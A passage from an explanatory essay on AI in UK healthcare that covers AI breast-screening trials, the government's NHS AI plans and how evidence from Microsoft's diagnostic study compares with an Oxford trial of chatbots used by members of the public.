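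The results since then are encouraging. The HSE's *The future of AI in breast screening*, an interview with the radiologist Gerald Lip, describes an evaluation in which AI rechecked mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. The radiologists looked again at those it flagged and found 10 per cent more cancers, most of them small and early. In Sweden's MASAI trial of 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers. In March 2026 Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* reported a study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London in which AI did better than a human specialist on 115,000 scans from five NHS screening services.

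These findings make the delay look more harmful than it did in 2021, since every year without a useful tool means missed cancers. People find the Swedish evidence persuasive because it comes from a large trial, but that trial tested a different arrangement, in which AI sorted the scans by risk and radiologists read the low-risk ones once and the high-risk ones twice. It cannot show that replacing one of Britain's two readers with AI is safe.

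Later that February Cellan-Jones published a more cheerful post, "Good news - yes, healthtech can transform lives". He wrote that he tried to accentuate the positive, but that the hype around health technology had perhaps made him "a little too cynical". He did not retract his criticism of Babylon, but the post suggests he knew the hype could make him too hard on products that worked.

### The government's plans for the NHS

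By this time ministers were talking much less about catastrophe than they had at the Bletchley summit, and much more about adoption. In January 2025 the Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Its 50 recommendations included more computing power, a national data library to open up public data, and a "scan, pilot, scale" approach, in which departments look for promising tools, try them out and spread the ones that work. It is not clear whether Cellan-Jones commented on the plan, but he thought the NHS was bad at the last of these steps.

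The 10-Year Health Plan followed that July and aimed to make the NHS the most "AI-enabled" care system in the world. NHS England has since announced a faster roll-out. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS* puts the investment at £10 billion over three years and the promised benefits at £41 billion. Much of the gain is supposed to come from an AI triage tool in the NHS app, which would direct patients to the right kind of care, and from ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. On Cellan-Jones's podcast, Dixon had recommended automatic note-taking as a good early use of AI. Another guest, the economist Angelique Acquatella, had found American doctors reluctant because they thought someone would still have to read the patient's whole history.

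BMJ Group pointed out that a new medicine has to pass a regulator and a value-for-money assessment before the NHS pays for it, and wanted evidence to guide spending on AI too. There is not much evidence from patients yet. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), based on feedback the public sent to Healthwatch England in 2025, concluded that AI might be causing as many problems as it was meant to solve. People with a complaint are more likely to write in, so the feedback is weak evidence of how common the problems are. A survey of the British public in King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) found that people were already asking chatbots for health advice but were anxious and divided about how far AI should go.

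### Medical chatbots since Babylon

Babylon's AI came before large language models. Newer systems are far better at diagnosis, so "little substance" is out of date as a statement about diagnostic ability. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) explains that both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The physicians could use reference materials, unlike those in an earlier Microsoft study of June 2025. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. This was a much harder test than Babylon's exam questions, because the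 system had to work out what information it needed.

But Helen Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, a *BMJ* column from May, cited a study in which chatbots working with real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35 per cent of cases. The study, an Oxford-led randomised trial called *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The chatbot users did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in about a third of cases and choosing the right next step in about 43 per cent.

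When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the chatbots did much worse because they left out important symptoms and often picked the wrong condition when a chatbot offered several, including the right one.

So the two figures measure different things. Microsoft tested how well a system could solve a case when it chose the questions and a case file supplied the answers, while the Oxford team tested how much a chatbot helped members of the public, who had to decide what to type and what to believe. The Oxford participants were acting out a scenario. Someone who was really ill might be frightened and do worse, or might describe real pain more fully than an imaginary one. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

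Salisbury argued that doctors know which details to pursue and which to set aside, and that a language model cannot reason this way. Microsoft's results of October 2026, five months after the column, are evidence against the second claim, because its system chose what to pursue. The results do not address her other point, that a simulated patient is much easier to question than a real one.

The triage tool for the NHS app will have to deal with real patients, who will be typing at home with no doctor to ask about anything they leave out. Microsoft's 83 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well the tool will cope with them. A trial with patients, which Babylon never ran, would be a far better guide.
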